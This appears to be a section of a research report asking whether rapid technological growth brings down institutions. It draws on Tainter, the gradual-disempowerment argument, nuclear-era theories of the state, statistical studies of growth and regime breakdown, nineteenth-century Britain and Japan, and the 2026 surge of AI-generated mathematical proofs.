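Tainter's mechanism does not directly support an argument from acceleration. In his account, societies become vulnerable to collapse when their efforts yield less and less, whereas forecasts of a singularity have capability growing faster and faster. He treated a new source of energy or a major invention as a way to postpone collapse, because it raises returns for a time. To argue that fast growth leads to collapse through his mechanism, one has to show that new capability creates problems, that institutions respond by becoming more complex,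 and that maintaining this complexity takes a growing share of the society's wealth.

The cost of keeping order can grow faster or slower than a society's wealth. Suppose that keeping order takes 20% of output and that its cost grows by 10% a year. If output grows by 7% a year, the cost would exceed the whole of output after about 58 years. If output grows by 12%, the cost takes a smaller share of output each year. Faster growth helps in this example unless it also raises the cost of keeping order.

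Tainter thought a modern state could no longer collapse by itself. Complex societies now fill the world, so if one disintegrated, a neighbour would absorb it or a great power would prop it up. The next collapse would therefore be global. Somalia's government fell three years after he published this, and no other state absorbed the country. His remarks on rivalry have held up better. States that compete as equals copy or counter each other's weapons, so each spends more without becoming safer.

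### Institutions that stop needing people

Hollowing out needs a separate explanation, because the institution stays in place and may even become more efficient. According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions serve people partly because people control them deliberately, through votes, strikes and purchases, and partly because institutions have depended on people to do their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more.

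A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work gains from educating them and letting them prosper. Its soldiers and police can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising, and its judges and officials use discretion in applying the law. If machines produced most of the wealth, guarded the streets and ran the offices, a government could keep its elections and courts but have much less reason to respond to them.

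The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or other outside income and needs little tax from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues describe such states as more independent of their citizens and able to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But the record is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. In Iran, the Shah's government needed few taxpayers but still needed people to pump the oil, and strikes by oil workers in 1978 helped to bring him down.

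Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution can reliably make up for the failure of another. If machines took most jobs, a government could tax the companies that owned them and pay everyone an income. The payments would keep people fed, but people would have less influence over the government because they would depend on it for money and it would no longer need their taxes.

In the past, regimes that badly failed their people eventually fell, because they needed those people to function. A state that machines could run would not need its citizens and might fail them indefinitely. In that respect, hollowing out could be worse than collapse, which at least leaves room for something new. The argument requires machines to become cheaper and better than people at enough of the work, but progress need not accelerate. Kulveit and colleagues assume it is gradual.

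Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios each loss of influence leads to the next, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, and that their conflicts could slow, reverse or redirect the process.

Jedlička also proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. A social singularity could therefore happen even if the technological one never did.

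Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth. This is a reason resistance might fail, but Jedlička is right that it does not show resistance would fail. However, strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work by withholding something a government needs, so resistance would probably have to come while the government still needed what people could withhold. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would act in time.

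### Three million times in ten years

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of what counts as collapse, because their destructive power grew enormously in a decade and well-informed people concluded that the state could no longer do its most basic job.

| Date | Explosion | Yield in tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | The largest conventional bombs | roughly 5 |
| July 1945 | Trinity, the first nuclear test | 21,000 |
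| May 1948 | Sandstone Yoke | 49,000 |
| May 1951 | Greenhouse George | 225,000 |
| November 1952 | Ivy Mike, the first full-scale hydrogen device | 10,400,000 |
| March 1954 | Castle Bravo | 15,000,000 |

The largest yield grew by a factor of about three million, doubling every five and a half months on average. But most of the growth came in two jumps, when weapon designers moved from chemical explosives to fission in 1945 and to fusion in 1952. From 1945 to 1951, the largest yield grew only about elevenfold.

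After 1954, growth in explosive yield nearly stopped. The largest nuclear explosion ever, a Soviet test in 1961, yielded about 50 million tons, little more than three times as much as Bravo. Had the pace of the first decade continued, a bomb in 1964 would have yielded 45 trillion tons. Armed forces had little use for a bomb that large and worked on speed, accuracy and numbers instead. Missiles cut the flight time between the Soviet Union and the United States from hours by bomber to about half an hour.

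A single bomb of the 1945 type could already destroy the centre of a city. For a government trying to protect its people, the decisive threshold therefore came before most of the growth in explosive yield.

### "One World or None"

Scientists who had worked on the bomb were among the first to draw political conclusions from it. *One World or None* (Masters and Way, 1946) collected essays on what the weapon meant, with a foreword by the physicist Niels Bohr. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2007), the book was its first formal publication and sold 100,000 copies at a dollar each. TIME's *World War III Preview* counted 17 scientists, generals and pundits among the contributors, including five Nobel prizewinners, and called the book a "calm, hair-raising warning".

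One essay described an atomic attack on New York, and another was titled "There Is No Defense". The book's argument was roughly that some bombs would always get through defences, that a few would be enough, and that other countries would soon have them. No country could then protect its people with its own forces, however strong. Inkstick describes world government as the contributors' leading conviction.

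Albert Einstein, who wrote one of the essays, had already proposed a world government with power over all military matters. TIME reported that he wanted the Soviet Union to write the first draft of the world government's constitution. He saw no hope in small steps, because the United States would keep the bomb secret while taking them. Other scientists had pointed out that only the manufacturing process was really secret, and that it would not stay secret for long. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

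The premises have held up better than the conclusion. Several other countries built the bomb, and no country can defend itself against a large missile attack, but world government now looks more remote than it did in 1945. The book's title set no deadline, so no single peaceful year can refute it, but eighty of them make it much harder to believe that there were only two possibilities.

*The Aftermath of War*, an essay from 1955, treated the danger of nuclear weapons as a sign that society had not yet adapted to the new level of technology and needed new rules. The wars since 1945 suggested what these rules would be, because the belligerents had not used everything they had. They were gradually moving towards limited war, without a world government to make them do so.

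### Herz's hard shell

The political scientist John Herz, a German Jew who had fled the Nazis, turned the scientists' alarm into a theory of the state. He had long been interested in how fragile states were. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, Herz (1957) called the state the "basic protective unit" and wrote that its meaning and function had become doubtful.

Stirk's *John H. Herz* (2005) explains the theory using the fuller version Herz published in 1959. A modern state had authority over a territory because it could keep foreign armies out. This "hard shell" made the state impenetrable in practice and allowed other states to recognise its borders. Herz traced the idea to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who held that rulers were sovereign if they could compel their subjects and no superior could compel them. In particular, no superior could have the right to keep garrisons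 on their land.

Weapons had destroyed an earlier order too. Herz compared the despair of his own time with that of the Renaissance poet Ariosto, who cursed gunpowder when it undermined the knights' power. He also quoted Samuel Johnson, who worried in the eighteenth century that no walls, mountains or seas would protect against an army "sailing through the clouds". By the twentieth century, economic blockade, propaganda and bombers had cracked the territorial state's protective shell, and nuclear weapons then bypassed it.

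Others shared Herz's view. Van Munster and Sylvest's *Reclaiming nuclear politics?* counts him among the "nuclear realists" of about 1952 to 1963, who thought that modern liberal society had to transform its foundations to avoid collective suicide. As late as 1967, Schlesinger's *European Security and the Nuclear Threat Since 1945* described a "partial disintegration of the traditional nation-state system" in Europe.

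Herz reconsidered a year later in *The Territorial State Revisited* (Herz, 1968). The editors of *Polity* wrote in their introduction that he "handsomely retracts" some of his earlier ideas, but the passages that Stirk quotes are more guarded. Herz admitted that he had been somewhat rash, and he saw signs of a "new territoriality". For example, long-range missiles had made the superpowers less dependent on foreign bases. But he feared that it was almost too late for this new territoriality to develop, and he expected the alternative to be "genuine, raw chaos" rather than world government. He had withdrawn his forecast of the state's demise more than the reasoning behind it.

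The theory missed that a state can last without a hard shell if stronger neighbours leave it alone. Herz noted in 1957 that the League of Nations had turned down Liechtenstein, which could not defend itself, and that the United Nations hardly considered whether its members could defend themselves. Liechtenstein joined the United Nations in 1990 and still governs itself.

### Which outcome occurred

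*The territorial trap* cites Herz's 1957 article as the standard starting point for debate over whether the territorial state is obsolete, but criticizes the debate for focusing mostly on whether such states are present or absent. By that standard, the state did not collapse. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, and most of them run courts, schools and tax offices.

The five tests give a less simple answer because they concern what happened to the work of protecting people. The governments of the two superpowers could no longer keep weapons out, so they tried to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. This was adaptation if a state's job is to prevent its people from dying in a foreign attack, but the function is gone if the job is to be able to stop an attack whatever the enemy decides, since no government facing a large nuclear arsenal has been able to do that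 for decades.

The first description seems better, since citizens care more about whether an attack happens than about how their government prevents it. But this protection differs in kind, because it depends on the enemy's judgement. Herz pointed out that each side has to guess what the other thinks it believes, and so on without end, until no sane calculation is possible. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles, so that each would stay vulnerable to the other's retaliation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

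An alliance partly replaced national defence for many smaller countries, including the western European ones that von Neumann had thought too small to defend themselves. West Germany relied on American weapons and had American troops on its soil, so by Leibniz's rule about garrisons it was not fully sovereign. The smaller countries transferred this one function in an orderly way when they joined an alliance, and they kept their other functions.

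Nuclear weapons also weakened parliaments. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Congress cannot debate while a missile is in the air, so the president alone can order a nuclear reply. Herz observed in the 1960s that governments were centralising control to react faster. Secrecy also made it harder for voters and legislators to judge nuclear policy. Congress has lost only part of its power over war, since it still votes on budgets and the Senate votes on treaties. Presidents have also had reasons other than nuclear weapons for fighting undeclared wars.

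There was also some risk of capture. President Eisenhower warned in 1961 about the combined influence of the armed forces and the arms industry. But the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, which would be surprising if the people who profit from warheads decided how many to keep.

### Good management or good luck

One reading of this history is that states survived because they managed the danger well. In 1963 the superpowers set up a direct line between their leaders and banned most nuclear tests. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, secrecy and export controls helped limit the number of nuclear states. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 of them in the 1970s, and in 2026 there are nine. Warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted, since books such as *One World or None* gave voters and politicians reason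 to be afraid. Jedlička finds this kind of corrective feedback missing from AI scenarios.

The states also had time to build this system. Much of it took shape between 1963 and 1972, after the largest yields had stopped growing. In the gap model's terms, growth by that measure had fallen close to zero while institutions were still responding, so the case is weak evidence about a capability that keeps accelerating.

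The other reading is that states were lucky. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five approaching American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. These incidents support both readings, because the warning systems failed but people caught the errors in time.

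Simple arithmetic shows how little one peaceful history can prove. Both superpowers have had the bomb since 1949, or for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war were the same every year, the chances would be as follows:

| Risk of war per year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of a war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

The record would be very surprising if the risk were as high as 4% a year. But it fits a risk of 1% almost as well as one of 0.1%, and a state that faces a 1% risk each year will more likely than not fail to protect its people within a century. The risk also varied, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in most other months. The record may be weaker evidence than it looks, because a full-scale war might have left few people alive to assess whether the state had survived.

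The peaceful decades show that a state need not collapse soon after it loses the ability to stop an attack, but they do not show that deterrence is unlikely to fail eventually. Deterrence is still being tested. Walker (2020) notes that no fully fledged nuclear state has given up its weapons, though some people count South Africa as an exception. The American Foreign Policy Council (2026) quotes a US official as saying that China could match American nuclear capabilities in as little as four or five years. Herz wondered in 1957 what would happen to the guessing game of deterrence if more than two major powers played it, and nobody yet has the experience to answer his question.

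## Whether fast growth has brought governments and social orders down

Economic growth provides many more cases to study than the nuclear arms race, which happened only once. Hundreds of governments have gone through booms and slumps since the French Revolution, and political scientists have recorded which ones fell and when.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that fast growth could destabilize poor countries. Many American officials in the early 1960s assumed that growth would make these countries peaceful and perhaps democratic.

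### Olson's winners and losers

Olson argued that fast growth moves people between jobs, regions and classes, which weakens the families, castes and guilds that gave them a place in society. He expected unrest from people who gained from growth as well as from those who lost. A weaver ruined by a factory has an obvious grievance, but a newly rich merchant may have one too if the old order still reserves high office for the aristocracy. Olson called this mismatch between economic and political power an almost Marxian "contradiction". He also noted that growth brings winners and losers alike to cities, where agitation can be easier.

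Olson also thought that fast growth could make most people poorer for a time, as a 2006 essay in The American Interest recounts. To build factories, a country has to consume less. Growth often brings inflation, and prices tend to rise before wages do. The gains may also go to only a few people. Suppose ten families earn 100 each, and growth then raises two of them to 300 while the other eight fall to 90. Average income has risen by 32%, but the typical family is 10% poorer. A country that has never had industrial unemployment is also unlikely to have a good system for relieving it.

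Olson's examples are weaker than his reasoning. Russia grew very fast before 1914, but its revolution came in the third year of a disastrous war. Czechoslovakia had the strongest economy in central Europe between the wars and later gave the Communists an unusually large vote in a free election, but Germany occupied the country and the Soviet army arrived in between. Olson also counted as evidence the rise in the Communist vote during the 1950s, when the government controlled the elections. He wrote that it would be absurd to try to explain instability by growth alone.

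### Huntington's ratios

The political scientist Samuel Huntington wanted to explain why some governments cope with upheaval better than others. Huntington (1965), in *Political Development and Political Decay*, argued that in much of the world, political participation was growing much faster than what Alexis de Tocqueville had called "the art of associating together". More people were voting, striking and joining movements, but parties, legislatures and civil services were too weak to deal with their demands. In his 1968 book *Political Order in Changing Societies*, he expressed the argument as three ratios:

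social mobilisation / economic development = social frustration

social frustration / opportunities to move up = political participation

political participation / strength of political institutions = political instability

Social mobilisation means the changes in what people know and expect that come with schools, newspapers and city life. Huntington had no common units for these quantities, so his ratios summarise his argument but cannot be used for calculation. The third ratio closely resembles the gap model's ratio of capability to institutions, with political demands in place of capability.

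Economic development is in the denominator of the first ratio because a growing economy helps to provide what schools and newspapers lead people to want. Huntington borrowed heavily from Olson, and *Economic Development and Sociopolitical Destabilization* (Korotayev, Vaskin and colleagues, 2018) reprints Huntington's nine-point summary of Olson's argument. But by Huntington's ratios, growth destabilises a country only if it raises expectations faster than it satisfies them, or if it creates groups that the country's institutions can't absorb. The worst case would be a country where education spreads quickly and the economy doesn't grow.

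### Which governments fell

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tested these ideas on 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that relied mainly on oil. They classified each country in each year as a democracy or a dictatorship. To count as a democracy, a country had to elect its government and legislature, and the opposition had to have some chance of winning. They counted how often democracies became dictatorships, and the reverse, in years after income per person had grown and in years after it had not.

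| | After a year without growth | After a year of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies that fell | 5.2% (19 of 363) | 1.6% (20 of 1,248) |
| Dictatorships that fell | 2.6% (21 of 803) | 1.8% (28 of 1,577) |

Przeworski and Limongi called the hypothesis that rapid growth destabilises regimes "simply false". Democracies were more than three times as likely to fall after a year without growth as after a year with it. The poorest, with incomes below $2,000 a person in 1985 prices, were the most fragile. They had 107 years without growth between them, and in 12 cases democracy fell the following year. No democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975, whether or not its economy was growing.

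The comparison between slow and fast growth matters more for Olson's theory. Each year, 1.7% of democracies fell when growth was below 5%, and 1.3% fell when it was above. The second rate implies that only about five democracies fell after roughly 380 years of fast growth. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 3%, so fast growth may be no safer than slow growth. But the figures do show that it is safer than a slump, because about 20 democracies would have fallen over the same years at the rate for economies without growth.

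The method also misses some of the events Olson had in mind. Przeworski and Limongi count successive dictatorships as a single regime, even when, in their own example, ayatollahs succeed a shah. By that rule, Fidel Castro's overthrow of the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista was not a change of regime, although Cuba was one of Olson's main examples.

*Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) studied military coups in 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. It found that coups were 21 times more likely in the poorest countries than in the richest, and less likely when the economy was growing. The Globalist describes a coup trap in which poverty leads to coups, and the resulting instability holds back growth. Krishnarajan's *Economic growth and coup attempts* describes the results of later research on growth and coups as inconclusive and contradictory,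 so the link between coups and poverty is better established than the link between coups and growth.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) comes closer to testing Olson's theory. It defines a regime as the written or unwritten rules by which a country chooses its leaders and keeps them in power, so a revolution that replaces one dictatorship with another counts as a breakdown. The data cover more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and colonies from 1789 to 2016. The paper estimates the chance that a regime will break down in the following year, allowing for its age, its level of democracy, and the country's income, population and region.

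Slow or negative growth again went with more breakdowns, and this held separately for coups and for popular uprisings. The effect is modest. If the growth figures are in percentage points, as their size suggests, five extra points of growth lower the odds of a breakdown by about 7%. Higher growth went with slightly more regime changes directed by the government itself, such as a planned move to elections, though that result could be due to chance.

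The evidence is less clear for the nineteenth century, when industry was spreading across Europe. Djuve and colleagues found no detectable link between growth and the survival of regimes from 1798 to 1881, but income figures for that period are rough and could hide a real effect. The statistical evidence against Olson is therefore good for the twentieth century, but there is hardly any evidence either way for the period that most resembles the sudden industrial change he described.

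Olson's defenders could reply that growth does its damage later, by raising hopes that a slump then disappoints. The sociologist James Davies proposed a theory of this kind in 1962. In *Income Growth and Revolutions*, Knutsen (2014) examined 150 countries from 1919 to 2003 and found that revolutions were more common after a boom followed by a slump, but largely because of the slump itself. Przeworski and Limongi also found that growth in earlier years made no difference, and that one bad year was enough.

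The tests support Huntington's theory somewhat better. He expected instability to be greatest in countries partway through modernisation, and Korotayev and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their overall index of unrest, covering 1960 to 2014, was 18.5% higher in middle-income countries than in poor ones, and 34% lower in rich countries than in middle-income ones. Coups were an exception and became rarer as income rose. *Wealth and Rebellion* similarly finds that unarmed revolutions peak at middle incomes, while armed ones decline with income.

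These results compare countries at different levels of income, not countries growing at different speeds. If the risk is highest at middle incomes, fast growth could even reduce a country's total risk by shortening its time there. The middle-income range in the study by Korotayev and colleagues runs from $3,250 to $11,600 per person. A country growing at 3% a year takes about 43 years to cross it, and one growing at 7% takes about 19. The faster-growing country is safer overall unless its yearly risk is more than twice as high.

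### Growth faster than the record

Nearly all the growth in these studies is below 10% a year. In the gap model, growth at that pace produces a far smaller mismatch between capability and institutions than 70% growth would. If institutions fail only once the mismatch passes some threshold, a century of data from below it could show no danger.

The best evidence on rapid growth comes from East Asia. According to Przeworski and Limongi's figures, income per person in South Korea rose from $911 in 1961 to $5,080 in 1987, or almost 7% a year. Mass protests then forced its military-backed government to accept a free presidential election while the economy was booming, but the courts, the civil service and the currency survived. Singapore grew slightly faster, and the same party still governs it. A generation of growth at 7% is therefore compatible with both democratization and continued rule by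 the same party, and neither country's institutions collapsed.

But this evidence is biased, because a country that falls into civil war stops growing and so never appears on a list of countries that grew quickly for thirty years. The countries on the list were also catching up, so they could buy machines that others had invented and copy laws that others had tried. If the richest economies began to grow at 30% a year, they would have no such examples to follow.

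China's experience supports one of Olson's mechanisms. Consumer prices rose by nearly 19% in 1988, and anger about inflation and corruption helped bring protesters to Tiananmen Square the next spring. The government used the army against them and stayed in power.

An average can also hide a rare disaster. The American Interest compares the statistical studies to the safety record of the Comet, the first jet airliner, which landed safely on most of its flights but crashed often enough to show that something was wrong with it. A general link between growth and stability doesn't rule out an exceptional case that matters more than all the others. Anyone who expects such a case has to explain what would make it different, and one possible difference is who receives the new income.

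### Britain while wages stood still

Olson's example of peaceful adaptation was Victorian Britain. Victoria came to the throne in 1837, near the end of a period that the economic historian Robert Allen calls Engels' pause. Friedrich Engels had described in the 1840s how English workers stayed poor while industry grew rich. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, gives these estimates of yearly growth:

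| Period | Output per worker | Average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (what wages could buy) rose by only 12%. Profits grew from 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth.

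Allen argues that new technology increased the demand for capital, which was scarce. The return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Owners invested part of their profits, but the stock of capital took decades to catch up with what the new technology required. It did so around the middle of the century, and wages began to rise along with output. In this account, the rise in inequality helped pay for the growth that eventually raised wages.

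The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes this. He thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than the usual estimates suggest, so that workers gained the most. Allen finds neither Clark's wage series nor his output series convincing.

The average also hides large differences between workers. Allen (2021) points out in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* that some workers gained from the new factories while the handicraft workers who competed with them lost. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820 and fewer than 50,000 by 1850. Yet national growth was slow throughout. At 0.63% a year, output per worker takes 110 years to double. Someone looking only at national growth rates would see nothing unusual in the years when the weavers lost their trade.

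Threshing machines similarly took away much of farm labourers' winter work, which was beating grain from the stalks by hand. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to break the machines, and over the following months the unrest spread across southern and eastern England. Farmers received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", the name of an imaginary leader.

In a 2020 study of these riots, the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used old newspaper advertisements to find out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots were about twice as likely in those parishes as elsewhere. Farmers who bought machines might have been harsher employers in other ways, so the economists also compared parishes by soil. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful, and it had nothing to do with a farmer's character. The link between machines and riots remained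 in this comparison. Riots were less common where labourers could find other work, and the machines provoked more of them where enclosure had already made people poor.

This is good evidence for Olson's claim that people displaced by growth rebel. But the government was never close to falling. Of the nearly 2,000 people tried, 19 were hanged and almost 500 were sent to Australia. The riots had more influence on the next election, in 1831. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that constituencies near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform.

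Manchester had become one of England's largest towns but had no member of Parliament, while Old Sarum, a nearly uninhabited hill in Wiltshire, had two. The House of Lords rejected a reform bill in October 1831, and rioters burned part of Bristol. The Lords gave way in 1832, after the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them. The Reform Act abolished 56 small boroughs, gave seats to Manchester and other industrial towns, and extended the vote to about one man in five in England and Wales.

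Two years later, Parliament replaced the system under which each parish looked after its own poor. The new law grouped parishes into unions under a central commission and was meant to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get help. Spending on poor relief fell by about a third within a few years.

By the five tests, Parliament adapted and poor relief was replaced in a fairly orderly way. But Olson's winners, the manufacturers whose wealth had outgrown their political influence, gained seats and votes, while his losers, the labourers who had broken the machines, got no votes and a harsher system of relief. So the state could survive the losers' discontent, at least while it was gaining the winners' support.

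The American Interest suggests that nineteenth-century Britain stayed calm more because its rules were well understood than because its growth was slow. The Reform Act crisis gives this some support, because both sides mostly fought over a bill, and the king could end the deadlock by using his existing power to create peers. West Germany and Japan after 1945 are further evidence, since both grew very quickly and remained stable under rules that the Allies had largely imposed.

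### Japan after 1868

Japan dismantled its old order in less than a decade, before it had much modern industry. The Tokugawa shoguns had ruled since the early seventeenth century through about 260 lords, whose domains had their own taxes, soldiers and often paper money. Samurai families made up 5 or 6% of the population and lived on hereditary stipends. In 1853 the United States sent steam warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Many samurai concluded that the shogunate could not defend the country, and in 1868 an alliance led by the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū overthrew it in the name of the emperor.

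Japan's institutions had fallen behind the military and industrial capability of other countries. Statistical tests of growth and stability can easily miss this kind of pressure from abroad, because they compare a regime's survival with the growth of its own economy.

The new government built replacements as it abolished the old institutions:

| Year | What the government ended | What replaced it |
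|---|---|---|
| 1871 | The domains | Prefectures under governors appointed from the capital |
| 1873 | The samurai's near-monopoly on military service | A conscript army |
| 1873 | Land taxes paid mainly in rice | A money tax on the value of land |
| 1876 | Samurai stipends | Government bonds that paid interest |

The lords gave up their domains without a fight, partly because the government took over their debts and let them keep generous incomes. The samurai were harder to satisfy. Their stipends took up about a third of government spending, and in 1876 the government replaced the stipends with bonds that were worth much less to most samurai. That year it also banned samurai from wearing swords in public.

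Several small revolts followed. In early 1877 Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the overthrow of the shogunate and create the new government, led the samurai of Satsuma in a large revolt against it. At least 30,000 men joined him. The new conscript army, which included many commoners, defeated them by September, and no later samurai revolt seriously threatened the state. Farmers had also rioted against conscription and the land tax, and in January 1877 the government cut the tax from 3% to 2.5% of the land's value.

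Olson's theory fits the rebels well, since they had lost their income, their rank and their role as soldiers. But they were reacting to the government's reforms, and large-scale industrial growth came later. The order of the reforms probably helped the government win, because it introduced conscription and the new tax three years before it ended the stipends. If it had ended them in 1871, it would have had to fight the samurai with a mostly samurai army. Russia's reformers in the 1990s, by contrast, dismantled old institutions before building new ones.

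The work that the domains had done continued, so this was an orderly replacement, but it ended the samurai as a class and a short civil war followed. Counting regimes hardly shows how much each change affected people's lives. Djuve and colleagues count only six regimes in Japan between 1789 and 2016, compared with 45 in Bolivia, where coups were frequent but often changed much less about how people lived.

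### A singularity in the past

The statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that the singularity has already happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog post he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion", he identified it with the industrial revolution and the long nineteenth century, and wrote that it was over by the end of 1918.

Shalizi found each of the usual features of a singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses could not foresee. Railways and telegraphs removed old limits of distance. People became closely bound to machines, and their ecology, mentality and social organisation changed profoundly. There were also vast, inhuman systems that processed information and kept expanding, which Shalizi identified as the market and modern bureaucracy.

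This was not a singularity in the mathematical sense, and British growth was not even fast. By Allen's estimates, output per worker did not quite triple between 1760 and 1900. Shalizi has better evidence for a prediction horizon. David Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and Karl Marx were among the best economists of the period, and all three expected real wages to stay roughly constant under capitalism, but British real wages rose by 123% between 1840 and 1900.

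Ulam wrote of human affairs that "could not continue," and many institutions did end between 1861 and 1922. Russia abolished serfdom in 1861, the United States abolished slavery in 1865, and Brazil abolished it in 1888. The Chinese monarchy fell in 1912, the Russian monarchy in 1917, the German and Austro-Hungarian empires in 1918, and the Ottoman sultanate in 1922. But the British Parliament, the Bank of England, the US Constitution, the Catholic Church and the older universities survived, though most of them changed considerably.

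War explains better than growth does which monarchies fell. The German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman monarchies all fell after losing the First World War, although Germany had grown rapidly and Ottoman Turkey had not. Russia's fell while its armies were losing. Britain and France won the war and kept their constitutions. China had little modern industry, but its dynasty fell after decades of defeats by more industrialized countries. Djuve and colleagues find the same pattern in wider data. Between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down in any year from 1880 to the First World War, while industry was spreading quickly, compared with close to 20% in the years just after each world war.

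Growth may still have helped to cause the war. The American Interest argues that Germany's leaders wanted their country to have a political role that matched its growing economy, and then feared that Russia would overtake it. If so, growth contributed to the fall of four empires through rivalry between states, which Olson's theory of discontent at home does not cover. Industry also made the war far more destructive than earlier ones, so it brought down states that might have survived a smaller defeat.

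Shalizi's singularity took about 150 years, and its end date is open to dispute. The economist Brad DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's argument, divides history since 1750 into two stages. The first, up to 1870, opened new possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns into which human life is likely to grow. On DeLong's view, the change was far from over in 1918, when most people still lived in the countryside.

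Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that no past transition was a strict singularity, because societies eventually made each disruption governable through new norms and institutions. This conflicts with Shalizi's conclusion, which Makrehchi doesn't discuss. They use "singularity" partly in different senses, since Shalizi asks whether life changed beyond recognition and Makrehchi asks whether people regained control of it.

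Both can be right about the nineteenth century, but "eventually" could mean more than a working life. Most English farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884, when a labourer who had broken a threshing machine in 1830 at the age of twenty would have been seventy-four.

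## Whether AI is outrunning the institutions around it

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had only weeks to respond to AI models that could solve their open problems. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. On 6 October, 39 days after training began, OpenAI released its 722 papers on 372 problems.

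Volunteer software projects, scientific laboratories and university computing departments have also had to respond to a sharp rise in AI capability. Each does several jobs, and a successor can take over one job smoothly while another stops being done.

### Proofs that arrive faster than people can read them

Mathematics journals check proofs, help specialists to understand them, and give authors credit that counts when they apply for jobs. The checking has changed most smoothly. Where a proof exists in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, software has taken over the referee's most laborious task. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but that takes much less reading. For example, a 199-page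 paper on the function that governs how prime numbers are spaced has a nine-line Lean statement.

People still had to check the remaining papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

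A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true but may not help anyone understand why. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, spent essentially all her time for several weeks on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which already had a Lean version. The conjecture concerns which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and she had worked on it since about 2009. She studied the proof with the help of an AI model and with other experts, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. Her public lecture on the proof in November lasted three hours and still left out part of the argument.

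By a rough estimate, mathematicians could fall far behind in reading AI's proofs. OpenAI's model used about three hours of computing per result, or some 1,100 hours for 372 results. If one specialist needed a month to understand each, the total would be 31 years of work. The field's tens of thousands of researchers could do that much work once. If OpenAI released as many results every month, 372 specialists would have to work on them full-time. If the monthly number then doubled every four months, the field would need nearly 24,000 specialists after two years. AI can also help people read proofs, as it helped Moshkovitz, so the shortfall depends on whether explanation speeds up as much as proof.

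There is already an example of a better release. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture posed by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis in 2009. By then, human experts had gone through the proof, and four of them had written a readable account. Aaronson was pleased but tired, "wondering when if ever we'll have time to digest it all".

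### Rationing the referees

*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. The essay is part of a series on how AI has reduced the effort of writing papers but not of refereeing them. Journals and preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, have responded mainly by limiting how many papers people can submit.

On 1 October, arXiv, the largest preprint server, introduced a limit on how many papers each author can submit, across all subjects. LaLIST's *Billet : Modération équitable, accès équitable et IA* (2026) describes the limit as provisional. According to the news digest BriefTea, it is two new papers a month, and submissions had more than doubled in two years. Yet Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the server received a record 42,152 papers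 that October. The limit restrains the most prolific authors but not a surge in the number of people who write papers, since about 21,000 people submitting two each would reach that total.

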